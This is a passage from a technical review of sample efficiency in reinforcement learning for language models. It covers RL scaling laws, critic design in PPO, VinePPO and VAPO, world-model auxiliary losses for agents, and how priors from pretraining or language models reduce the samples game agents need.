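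For a given network and answer length, ten times the RL computation means ten times the rollouts, so the law also bears on sample efficiency in Dorner's sense. Suppose, for illustration, that one network gains five points from each tenfold increase in rollouts, and a better-pretrained network scores five points higher after the same amount of RL. If both improve at the same rate, the second would reach the first's score with a tenth of the rollouts. Networks with more pretraining tended to improve faster, however, which means the second network's lead would have been smaller earlier in training. If it gained ten points per tenfold increase, it would need about a third of the rollouts. Because scores rise with the logarithm of rollouts, a modest improvement in the starting point can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed.

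The law's predictions for runs left out of the fit had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points. When Shen and colleagues predicted all the largest network's runs from those of the smaller ones, the error was 4.8 points, so extrapolating to much larger models would be risky. The straight-line form also can't hold forever, because scores level off. Only the 20-million-weight networks trained long enough to show this. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and networks with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

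These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' warning about loss. Loss and coverage probably improved together because Shen and colleagues' networks all learned from the same kind of data. After SFT and before RL, pretraining loss predicted pass@16 even better than it predicted pass@1. When developers change the mixture of data, as Bansal and colleagues did by adding mathematics, average loss over all text may be a much poorer predictor of coverage on one task. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, but those checkpoints also shared one main training run.

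### Does RL only sharpen the starting policy?

Researchers disagree about whether RL adds new abilities or only sharpens the policy, making answers it already favours more likely. Yue and colleagues argued for sharpening in 2025, because base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions on pass@k when k was large. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any question on each attempt, and after RL it always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest. RL has raised pass@1 from 2% to 90% but lowered pass@256 from 99% to 90%. Shen and colleagues found some support for both sides. In their larger networks, RL barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard ones, it also lifted some correct moves from below 5% into the network's top three, while strengthening wrong moves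 elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL directly on a checkpoint raised both. A k of 16 or 32 is a weak test of a claim about large k, so these results don't settle the dispute. Raising a 2% success rate to 90% improves sample efficiency either way, but if RL only sharpens, coverage limits what the model can eventually learn as well as how fast it learns.

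### Do larger models need fewer rollouts?

Bansal and colleagues found no larger gain from RL in a larger model, and Shen and colleagues found a small effect of size. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, report that larger models learn consistently more from the same data. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics problems, and fitted the error rate E, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, to

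$$\log E = -k(N)\log D + \text{constant}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here D is the amount of training data, and the constant depends on the size of the model. A larger k means errors fall faster. $K_{\max}$ is the limit k approaches in very large models, and $N_0$ is the model size at which k reaches half of $K_{\max}$.

For base models, one of Tan and colleagues' fits gives $K_{\max}$ = 0.163 and $N_0$ = 17 billion. To cut its errors by a tenth, a model then needs this much more data:

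| Weights | Increase in data needed for a tenth fewer errors |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 9.2-fold |
| 14 billion | 4.2-fold |
| 32 billion | 2.7-fold |
| 72 billion | 2.2-fold |

The requirement falls by more than half from 7 to 14 billion weights but barely changes from 32 to 72 billion, which is the saturation Tan and colleagues report. The exact shape of this saturation is uncertain, because another of their fits to the same models gives 7.9-fold for 7 billion weights and 2.5-fold for 72 billion, and they had no larger Qwen2.5 model to test.

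Much of the disagreement over size disappears once it is clear what each study measured:

| Study | Models | Measure | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 1 and 4 billion weights | Percentage points gained by the end of RL | No larger gain |
| Shen and colleagues | 20 to 680 million weights, chess | Percentage points gained per tenfold increase in RL computation | Small, weaker than that of pretraining tokens |
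| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion weights | Proportional fall in errors for a proportional increase in data | Large, levelling off above 32 billion |

Suppose RL takes a small model from 10% to 30% accuracy and a large one from 40% to 60%. Both gain 20 points, so Bansal and colleagues' measure shows no difference. But the small model's errors fall from 90% to 70%, a relative drop of 22%, while the large model's fall from 60% to 40%, a relative drop of 33%, so the large model is the better learner by Tan and colleagues' measure. Both measures are valid, but a proportional one favours models that start out strong.

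The studies also differ in what they held constant. Bansal and colleagues gave both models 50 billion tokens, which is 50 per weight for the small one and only 12.5 for the large one. The larger model may have had too little training for its size to make a visible difference. Tan and colleagues used published models, whose pretraining they didn't control. The larger ones also began with higher success rates, so more of their early groups would have provided a training signal. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore be due to coverage.

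Tan and colleagues' results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models, using the same learning algorithm. By their fits for instruction-tuned models, a Llama with 70 billion weights needs about 4.1 times the data to cut its errors by a tenth, while a Qwen2.5 with 72 billion needs about 2.7 times. Differences in pretraining are the obvious candidate explanation, especially since Qwen's data may have included similar mathematics problems, but the models also differ in architecture and instruction tuning.

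D counts questions, not rollouts. In tests with 7-billion-weight models, Tan and colleagues found that groups of 32 rollouts per question gave the lowest error for a given number of questions, while the best group size for a given amount of computation depended on how much computation was available. With the total amount of training held fixed, repeating each question up to 25 times caused no significant loss in performance, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit. The model writes new answers each time a question is repeated, so repeating questions doesn't mean reusing old rollouts.

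### Better pretraining saves rollouts

Under Dorner's definition, a saving in samples counts whether it comes from the RL algorithm or from the network's starting point, so better pretraining can make RL more sample-efficient. If more mathematics in the pretraining data raises a model's success rate from 2% to 25%, the same GRPO algorithm needs about 9 answers per useful group instead of 54. An increase from 0.01% to 2% reduces the number from about 10,000 to 54.

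This weakens the conclusion that little of the game-era gain is left for language models. Pretrained features may already be good enough for mathematics, but how often the model succeeds depends on the task. When a strong model already succeeds a quarter of the time, better coverage can save almost no attempts, because each group still needs eight answers. On problems that the model solves once in ten thousand attempts, the potential saving is larger than any that game agents gained from augmentation or self-prediction. Researchers who compare RL algorithms on a fixed base model won't see this saving, and those who compare different base models may mistake it for progress in RL.

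Pretraining also takes computation, and Shen and colleagues estimated how best to divide computation between pretraining and RL. According to their fitted law, the best share for RL rises from about 20% for a network of 50 million weights to 28% for one of 680 million. Most of the computation still goes to pretraining, but its returns diminish, and once the starting policy is reasonably good, additional computation helps more in RL.

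Better coverage removes only part of the inefficiency of learning. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, even at a success rate of one half, when over 99% of groups of eight sampled answers contain both successes and failures and so provide a learning signal.

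## What pretraining leaves undone: judging actions and predicting consequences

Pretraining text contains many worked solutions but almost none of the model's own attempts. Next-token prediction therefore gives a model little practice at estimating whether its own half-finished answer will turn out right, or at predicting what its actions will cause in an unfamiliar environment, such as a new online shop. Game agents had to learn both skills, and some of their largest gains came from learning them better. If language models still lack these skills, methods developed for game agents may help even where pretrained features are good.

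### One reward for a whole answer

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps. Just before the fourth step, it would go on to reach the right answer 30% of the time. Just after it, the figure is 90%. The other steps barely change its chances. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, define the credit a step deserves as

$$A_t = p(\text{correct}\mid s_{t+1}) - p(\text{correct}\mid s_t)$$

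where $s_t$ is the question plus the answer so far. The fourth step gets +0.6 and the others get about zero. When Kazemnejad and colleagues measured this on MATH problems, most steps had little or no effect on the model's chances.

Because GRPO spreads credit evenly over an answer, the irrelevant steps get as much as the fourth. The undeserved credit eventually cancels out, because irrelevant tokens appear about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, and in wrong answers their advantage is negative. But this takes many rollouts, and until then the updates are noisy. A critic could reduce this noise and carry over what it learned from earlier rollouts, whereas GRPO starts afresh with every question.

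### Good features and a poor critic

Developers usually make a critic by copying the fine-tuned language model, or a reward model that scores finished answers, and replacing its output layer with one that gives a single number. The critic therefore starts with pretrained features. If good features were enough, it should quickly learn to judge answers well.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this with DeepSeekMath 7B. At each step of an answer, they sampled 256 fresh continuations and took the share that succeeded as the true chance of success. Few of the PPO critic's estimates were accurate to within 0.05 early in training, and the proportion that were rose only gradually to 65%. They also asked the critic to rank five possible next steps. For most of training, it ranked the best one first about as often as a random pick would. Its errors grew towards the end of an answer, perhaps because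 early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more.

The same critics scored well on a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. The two results are compatible if the critics mostly recognise which questions are easy. Some questions are far easier than others, so this alone could explain most of the variance, even if the critics can't tell which step of an answer helped. Pretrained features should also be good for recognising an easy question from its text.

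VinePPO, an alternative to PPO, has no critic. At each step it samples nine continuations from the current policy and averages their rewards. If three of nine succeed before a step and seven of nine after it, the step gets an advantage of +0.44. Each estimated success rate is noisy, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but unbiased. With the 7B model, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about 1.5 times less time. With a 1.1B model, it took 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time.

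These savings don't extend to rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method 64 answers per question, but that count excludes the continuations VinePPO samples to judge those answers, about 90 for a ten-step answer. VinePPO's results show that better credit assignment is valuable, but the method needs extra sampling to achieve it and has to restart from the middle of an answer. Restarting is easy with text, because the developer can put the partial answer back into the prompt, but it may be impossible for an agent that has just placed an order on a live website.

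Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that a strong starting policy justifies this extra computation. A game agent with random weights improves fastest by collecting more experience, so careful updates are a poor use of computation. When the model is already capable, it makes more sense to use computation to get each update right.

### Why critics failed on long answers

The problem gets worse when a model reasons at length before answering. When researchers at ByteDance applied ordinary PPO to a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces both changes to two faults in the critic.

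The first came from its starting weights. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it serves as a critic, its estimate rises as the answer gets longer, and each new token seems to have improved the model's chances. PPO adds these apparent improvements together:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big)$$

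Here V is the critic's estimate and r is the reward, which is zero until the answer ends. Early tokens have more tokens after them, so they receive more of this false credit. Yuan and colleagues think this bias is why the answers got shorter.

The second fault was the setting λ = 0.95, which developers had copied from RL on Atari and simulated robots. It gives the final reward a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places earlier. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the training signal for almost every token before the end therefore comes from the critic's own estimates, which were already wrong.

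Yuan and colleagues corrected the first fault by training the critic before RL. They froze the policy, sampled answers from it, and trained the critic to predict the final reward. The critic's errors fell quickly while it learned the right range of values, then more slowly as it began to learn which tokens helped. Training it for 100 steps gave better results than 50 or 150. To correct the second fault, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reached every token undiminished. They used a slightly lower λ for the policy.

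Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both corrections and made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. They also added a small loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Both groups of experiments used AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition:

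| Experiment | Method | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| | GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |
| | Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for critic and policy | 29.4% |
| | Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for the critic and 0.99 for the policy | 41.9% |
| *VAPO* | Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| | VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| | VAPO without separate λ settings | 33% |
| | DAPO, an improved form of GRPO with no critic | 50% |
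| | VAPO without imitation of its own correct answers | 54% |
| | VAPO | 60% |

The rise from 11% to 60% with critic pretraining mostly measures how much a bad critic hurts performance. A comparison with methods that have no critic is a better measure of what a good one adds. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the gain over GRPO, which has no critic, was about six points, or ten when they allowed longer answers. There was almost no difference on graduate-level science questions or programming contests, though most of the training data was mathematical.

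VAPO beat DAPO by ten points on AIME 2024, but about six of those points disappear without the imitation loss, which DAPO doesn't have. The remaining four are the best available estimate of the critic's contribution, though a rough one because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. VAPO also reached DAPO's score in 60% of the update steps. If each step used the same number of rollouts, that is a 1.7-fold saving, to which the critic and the imitation loss both contributed. This is useful, but much smaller than the 8-fold to 106-fold saving that game agents seem to have gained from sources other than features.

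On AIME, λ = 1 for the policy was clearly worse than 0.99. Ahmadian and colleagues' argument for λ = 1 on short replies therefore doesn't carry over to long reasoning, where one reward covers many more tokens.

Pretraining seems to have made critics harder to use at first. In games, the policy and the critic both start out random, so a bad critic can do little harm. A pretrained policy already reasons well, and Yuan and colleagues observed that the stronger the policy was, the more it needed a critic that matched it. But about 100 training steps were enough to produce a useful critic, so it probably had most of the features it needed already. It still had to be trained on how this particular policy's answers turn out.

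### Predicting the results of actions

SPR and EfficientZero trained game agents to predict the consequences of their own actions. Pretraining gives a language model general knowledge about websites and household objects, but the model may be unable to predict how a particular shop's search page responds to a badly worded query.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained language models to make such predictions. They started with expert demonstrations, each a sequence of situations and the actions the expert chose. In every situation, they also tried several alternative actions and recorded what happened. One of their methods, implicit world modelling, trains the model to predict the resulting situation:

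$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

where s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is what the environment returned, such as an error message or a new page. All of these are text, so the loss is ordinary next-token prediction. The same network then learns to imitate the expert. In their other method, self-reflection, the model sees the results of both the expert's action and the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

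Neither method uses rewards. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B in five of the eight environments:

| Environment | Imitation only | With outcome prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (varied websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
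| SearchQA (questions that need web searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |

SearchQA scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, and the other scores are success rates. Across eight environments and three models, outcome prediction raised the score by about 5 points on average and self-reflection by about 6.5. Both beat imitation in every case. Outcome prediction did especially well in predictable environments such as WebShop, while self-reflection helped more on tasks with long plans and many constraints. The gains persisted on WebArena with a 70-billion-weight model, so they aren't limited to small models.

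Two control experiments suggest that the outcomes themselves matter. In one, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing the results of any alternatives. Its success rate on WebShop fell to 25.0%, far below plain imitation. In the other, Zhang and colleagues used the alternative actions as examples of what not to do. This raised the success rate only to 53.1%, and training soon collapsed.

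So an auxiliary loss can still help a pretrained model, but in this case it required extra interactions with the environment. Zhang and colleagues gave each method the same number of weight updates but didn't match the number of interactions. In ALFWorld, the demonstrations contain 21,031 actions, and outcome prediction used eight alternatives for each, which adds about 168,000 interactions. If a typical attempt at a household task takes 30 actions, that is enough for about 5,600 full attempts. SPR needed no extra interactions because it trained its predictions on play that the agent had already stored for RL.

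The clearest benefit is that both methods need fewer demonstrations. On WebShop, either method did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. On ALFWorld, half were enough. This helps most where expert demonstrations are hard to collect and actions are easy to try. It helps less on real websites, where an agent may have no safe way to try eight wrong actions from the same page.

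Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on three environments, with the same settings and number of steps for each starting point. Models that had learned from outcomes finished ahead of those that had only imitated experts. The gap sometimes widened or narrowed during RL but never reversed. GRPO without any earlier training on the task did worst and was unstable. Better preparation therefore led to a higher score for the same amount of RL, although a full count of samples must include the interactions used in preparation.

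It is hard to say whether the extra training improved the model's features or just its starting policy. The training raised success rates before RL began, so GRPO had more useful groups to learn from. This could explain the later advantage without any change in how the model represents a web page. But outcome prediction doesn't directly train the choice of actions, so its effect must pass through the shared weights. That is some evidence for better features, or at least for knowledge of the environment that pretraining had not supplied.

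### Written feedback and demonstrations

Some environments return more than a score, such as an error message identifying the line that may have caused a program to fail a test. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward doesn't use this message. In self-distillation from feedback, which researchers were exploring in 2026, the model recomputes the probability of each token in its failed answer with the message in its prompt. Training then moves the probabilities it assigns without the message towards these new ones. Tokens that the message identifies as mistakes become less likely, while the probabilities of unrelated tokens change little.

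This could do part of a critic's job without a separate network. A model can use an error message to correct itself only if it already understands such messages, which game agents never did. But any gain over ordinary GRPO comes partly from the extra information in the message, so a fair baseline should also be given the message, perhaps in the prompt for a second attempt.

Demonstrations are another source of information that RL usually leaves out. Bansal and colleagues tried to combine them with RL in a single training step. They calculated one update from a batch of GRPO rollouts and another from a batch of worked solutions, both starting from the same weights, then applied the average. Each update had its own optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes using running averages of past gradients. Separate optimizers keep large gradients in one kind of training from distorting the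 step size for the other.

The combined update gave the highest pass@32 on GSM8K of any method that used one demonstration per problem, at every pretraining checkpoint tested. SFT followed by RL uses the same demonstrations, so the advantage over it can't come from extra information. The combined update also preserved the model's performance outside mathematics, whereas methods with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. But its pass@1 was lower than that of RL alone or SFT alone. The demonstrations seem to have kept a wider range of solutions likely without making the model more reliable at choosing among them. The gain is closer to better coverage than to better features or credit assignment.

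The experiment can't show whether the combined update saves rollouts, because Bansal and colleagues trained every method until it stopped improving, however long that took. They also cite Limozin and colleagues (2026), who warned that several earlier methods for mixing SFT with RL had looked good only because the SFT baselines were weak, and that correctly implemented SFT followed by RL could match or beat those methods.

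### Rewards from ordinary text

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried using RL for next-token prediction. In their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, the model reads the start of a text, reasons about how it might continue, and predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the model on groups of eight attempts. In principle, this turns any text into a source of verifiable rewards.

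Despite its name, the experiment started with a model that was already pretrained, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had also learned to reason from another model's answers. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, and Dong and colleagues removed tokens that a small model could easily predict. On the hardest remaining tokens, accuracy was 20.4% with ordinary next-token prediction and 23.8% with reasoning after training. Before training, the model scored only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so it also had to learn this unusual task.

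They then trained both the original model and the one with Reinforcement Pre-Training using ordinary RL on 256 questions, and tested them on 200 others. The original model improved from 51.2% to 52.7%, and the one with Reinforcement Pre-Training improved from 56.3% to 58.3%. The model with Reinforcement Pre-Training started about five points higher, but it gained only half a point more from RL than the original did, a difference equivalent to one test question. Reinforcement Pre-Training seems to have produced a better starting policy, but there is little evidence that it made learning faster.

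The head start also took a lot of compute. Training ran for a thousand steps, with 256 contexts per step and eight attempts at each, or about two million rollouts in total. Dong and colleagues didn't compare this with two million rollouts of ordinary RL on the same competition problems. Their main control was further next-token training on the same text, which cut the model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%. This is a weak baseline because next-token training on solutions probably disrupted the long reasoning that the model relied on.

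Ordinary next-token prediction also gets more information from each token, because it learns more than whether a guess was right, and it needs no rollout. Any advantage of the method must therefore come from practice at reasoning. The method makes most sense when there is plenty of text but few questions with checkable answers, because it is then worth running more rollouts to reduce the number of labelled questions needed.

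### Altered images

Data augmentation is the best-supported way of improving features in game agents, so it makes sense to look for a similar gain in vision-language models. Most of the evidence that RL needs to change pretrained features only slightly comes from text models. An encoder trained on general images might still miss a small mark in a diagram that determines the answer to a geometry problem.

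NoisyRollout, a 2025 method, applies augmentation to this kind of model. For each question, the model writes some answers from the original image and others from a distorted copy, and the method compares them all in one group. The distortion changes how the model reads the image, so its answers vary more. Unlike DrQ, NoisyRollout uses augmentation mainly to vary what the model tries, so an improvement from it wouldn't by itself show that the pretrained features were poor.

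Game-style augmentation is also riskier for these models. Shifting a Breakout frame by four pixels rarely changes the best move, but cropping an image can remove a label that a geometry question depends on, and changing the colours can make a chart question unanswerable. Researchers could check whether the features are at fault by training on original and mildly altered images with the same number of rollouts, then testing separately whether the model reads fine details more accurately.

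## The reverse test: giving game agents prior knowledge

A language model gets both its features and its starting policy from pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much training each one saves. In games, researchers can supply them separately. If RL agents need so much play mainly because they lack prior knowledge, an agent given that knowledge should need far less, and comparing the reductions should show which kind of knowledge matters most.

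### Features from recorded play

*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021) trained an image encoder on recorded Atari play, then gave the agent the usual 100,000 decisions in each game. Its method, SGI, does not use the game's score during pretraining. The encoder learns to predict the features of the next few screens, as in SPR, and to identify which action led from one screen to the next. It also learns from made-up goals, which reward the agent for reaching the features of another recorded screen. The agent then has to learn from real rewards which actions are worth taking.

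The benefit depended heavily on who had produced the recordings:

| Source of the recordings | Steps per game | Median, human-normalised | Mean, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0 | 34.3% | 56.5% |
| Random play | 6 million | 32.6% | 88.8% |
| An agent that seeks novelty | 6 million | 45.6% | 83.8% |
| DQN agents early in training | 5 million | 58.9% | 114.4% |
| DQN agents throughout training | 3 million | 67.9% | 114.9% |

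Pretraining on the best recordings doubled the median score, while pretraining on random play barely changed it. The best recordings came from agents that had already learned the same games from reward, so they contain a lot of competent play, much as pretraining text contains worked solutions. They also hold 30 times as many steps as Atari 100k allows. This kind of pretraining saves samples only if the recordings already exist.

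The gain also depended on network size. With DQN's three-layer encoder, SGI reached a median of 42.3%, hardly better than the 41.5% of SPR, which is roughly the same agent without pretraining. The largest encoder, pretrained on 6 million steps, reached 75.3%. BBF later reached 91.7% starting from random weights, so on this benchmark better algorithms eventually raised scores more than pretrained features had.

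Another of these experiments comes close to testing whether pretraining uses up the gain from feature-learning methods. Schwarzer and colleagues trained agents with and without SPR's self-prediction loss during the 100,000 decisions, and with and without SGI pretraining beforehand:

| | Median without the loss | Median with the loss | Mean without the loss | Mean with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
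| No pretraining | 16.1% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 56.5% |
| SGI pretraining | 45.2% | 67.9% | 111.4% | 114.9% |

Without pretraining, the self-prediction loss multiplies the median score by 2.1 and the mean by 1.8. After pretraining, it multiplies the median by 1.5 and the mean by only 1.03. The gain in the mean almost disappears, as expected from the argument about language models, but a little over half of the gain in the median remains on a logarithmic scale. The median may be the better guide here, because removing the loss from the pretrained agent lowered the score in 19 of the 26 games.

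But training can damage a pretrained encoder, so the surviving gain may come from the loss protecting the encoder rather than from new features. Schwarzer and colleagues got a median score of 42.9% when RL changed the encoder at the normal learning rate, 49.9% when they froze it, and 67.9% when they used a learning rate 100 times lower. Pretrained game features therefore worked best when RL changed them slowly, which fits the small weight changes that RL makes in language models.

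A later experiment measures more cleanly how much features help on their own. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained an encoder on screens from partly trained DQN agents, without using actions or rewards. They then froze it and trained only a small policy network on top for 100,000 steps. The interquartile mean was 45.1%, compared with 33.7% for SPR and 63.1% for SR-SPR, both trained from scratch. The comparison is rough because the agents differ in other ways, but the pretrained features didn't remove most of the difficulty.

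### Features from photographs and videos

A language model's pretraining text covers far more than the task it will later practise. The nearest equivalent for robots is an encoder trained on ordinary photographs or on videos of people. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared three such encoders, PVR, MVP and R3M, with a small network that started from random weights. The pretrained encoders stayed frozen, as their designers had intended.

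Hansen and colleagues trained policies on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, with each policy learning by imitating 100 demonstrations. The network trained from scratch succeeded 19.4% of the time, compared with 44.0% to 64.0% for the pretrained encoders. Adding the small random image shifts that DrQ uses raised the from-scratch network's success rate to 63.1%, about level with the best pretrained encoder. Much of the apparent value of pretraining had come from comparing it with a weak baseline. The network trained from scratch was also competitive in their RL experiments and on a real robot arm.

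Pretraining did help once the encoders could adapt. Fine-tuning R3M on the demonstrations with image shifts raised its success rate from 64.0% to 80.5%, but fine-tuning without them lowered it to 55.5%. Hansen and colleagues blame a gap between the real scenes in the pretraining data and the simulated scenes in the tests. They also note that existing robot benchmarks are too visually simple for a more general encoder to show an advantage. With only ten demonstrations, however, every method did much worse, and the pretrained encoders were only slightly ahead. They conclude that learning which actions to take was probably a bigger obstacle than learning to interpret the images.

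These results limit premise 3 more than they contradict it. Mathematical text is similar to the mathematics problems that language models are then trained on, whereas holiday photographs look little like a simulated hand. General features can work very well for one task and need substantial changes for another.

### Behaviour copied from people

Giving agents examples of human behaviour had a much larger effect in Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft tools from them. OpenAI's researchers recorded contractors' play along with their key presses and mouse movements, and used the recordings to train a network that infers a player's actions from video. They used this network to label a huge collection of online videos with actions, then trained a policy to imitate the players.

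In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the pretrained policy could sometimes make a crafting table before any RL, a task that takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. RL alone could not learn to do this. RL that started from the pretrained policy went on to make diamond tools, which take a skilled player over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. A ratio of the samples each agent needed would not be meaningful, because the agent without the prior never reached a score at which the two could be compared.

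The Minecraft result doesn't isolate the effect of copied behaviour, because the pretrained policy also carries over its features. Schwarzer and colleagues' Atari experiments help separate the two, because they also pretrained an agent by imitating the actions in their best recordings. Its median score was 13.9% before RL and 54.8% afterwards, less than the 67.9% that SGI reached from the same recordings. In Atari 100k's games, random play usually earns some reward, so copying behaviour helps no more than having good features. In Minecraft, a reward can lie hundreds of correct actions away, and without copied behaviour the agent doesn't learn at all.

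### A language model that suggests moves

A language model can supply behaviour for games it has never practised. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, left the language model's weights alone and asked it for five candidate actions in each situation. A separate network, trained by Q-learning, estimated the value Q of each candidate, and the agent chose among them with probability

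$$P(a_i) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha)}$$

where α controls how strongly it prefers the best one. As the number of candidates grows, this approaches the policy that is best under a KL penalty, with the language model as the prior and Q in place of the reward.

In the household game ALFWorld, the agent can have up to 50 actions to choose from. Suppose a task needs six particular actions in a row. Choosing at random succeeds about once in 15.6 billion attempts with 50 options, but once in 15,625 if the list is cut to five and always includes the right action. When the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded games, the better of two ordinary Q-learning methods scored 0.27 on tasks that involve picking up objects. The language model alone scored 0.19, and the best combination of Q-learning and the language model scored 0.80.

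Yan and colleagues also measured how much a language model reduced the samples needed. In the cooking game Overcooked, their agent learned to deliver a salad from about 1,000 recorded steps. The same learning method without the language model still failed with 12,000 steps and succeeded with 24,000, so the reduction was roughly 12-fold to 24-fold. The result covers only one task with at most eight possible actions, but the figure comes close to Dorner's definition.

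Exploration can't explain that saving, because both agents learned from existing recordings and couldn't try anything new. The short list helped the agent judge actions. Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in its data, and an agent that considers only plausible actions makes fewer of these errors. A prior over behaviour can therefore also make credit assignment easier.

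### A prior that has to keep learning

Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, combined a language model with UniZero, an agent that searches a learned model of the game, as MuZero does. The search begins with a guess about which moves are promising. PriorZero mixes the world model's guess with the language model's in equal parts:

$$P(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{world model}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{language model}}(a)$$

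It does this only for the first move of each search. Later positions exist only as the world model's internal states, so the language model has no text to read. In one text adventure, the agent kept walking in and out of a closet. The world model still favoured the closet, but the language model put most of its probability on going west towards the hallway, and the mixture of the two broke the loop.

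The amount of training saved varied a lot from game to game. PriorZero reached high scores much earlier than UniZero in two text adventures with scarce rewards. In a third, Detective, UniZero gained quickly at first and PriorZero overtook it only later. On BabyAI, a set of 18 instruction-following tasks in a grid of rooms, the two learned at similar rates at first, and PriorZero finished with an average score of 0.82 to UniZero's 0.79. On one of those tasks, however, PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero learned nothing useful. With three runs per method, the small difference in average scores is weak evidence, but the large difference on that one task fits the Minecraft result that prior knowledge helps most where unaided exploration finds no reward.

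A fixed prior wasn't enough, however. When Xiong and colleagues froze the language model, its guidance helped early but later held the agent back, because the model couldn't learn how the particular game worked. In the full method, the world model's value estimates train the language model, so each action gets its own credit. Starting this training before the estimates were reliable ruined performance in Zork1, a long game of dungeon exploration, and so did removing the search. Even with a pretrained prior, the agent needed to predict consequences and judge its actions.

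### Games that are new to the player

Dubey and colleagues ran the opposite test, taking prior knowledge away from people. When they masked the familiar visual cues in a platform game, players took more than ten times as long. The players kept their general intelligence and lost only their knowledge of what the objects were. However, the figure measures time rather than actions, and disguising the objects may also have made the screen harder to read, so the value of the priors themselves could be smaller.

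ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses games that are new to both people and AI systems. It compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that wins only after much trial and error scores poorly. People can solve all the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 0.50% at the March release. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

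So a pretrained model can now learn an unfamiliar game in few actions, although older models with extensive pretraining could not. The score doesn't measure how many rollouts it took to train the model, or how much pretraining contributed compared with the RL that followed. Memory also affects the score. On a different harness, with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the same model scored 99.9%.

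### Go without human games

In Go, removing prior knowledge seemed to help. DeepMind trained the first version of AlphaGo to predict human moves before it played against itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that the policy trained on 30 million positions in this stage and predicted the human move 57% of the time. After RL, the policy won 80% of games against the version that had only imitated people. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and became stronger than the first version.

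Human games saved AlphaGo some training at the start. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) charts playing strength and shows AlphaGo ahead early on, thanks to its supervised training, before AlphaGo Zero overtakes it. By Dorner's measure, which system is more sample-efficient depends on the score chosen, because AlphaGo reaches a moderate level sooner but never reaches AlphaGo Zero's final level.

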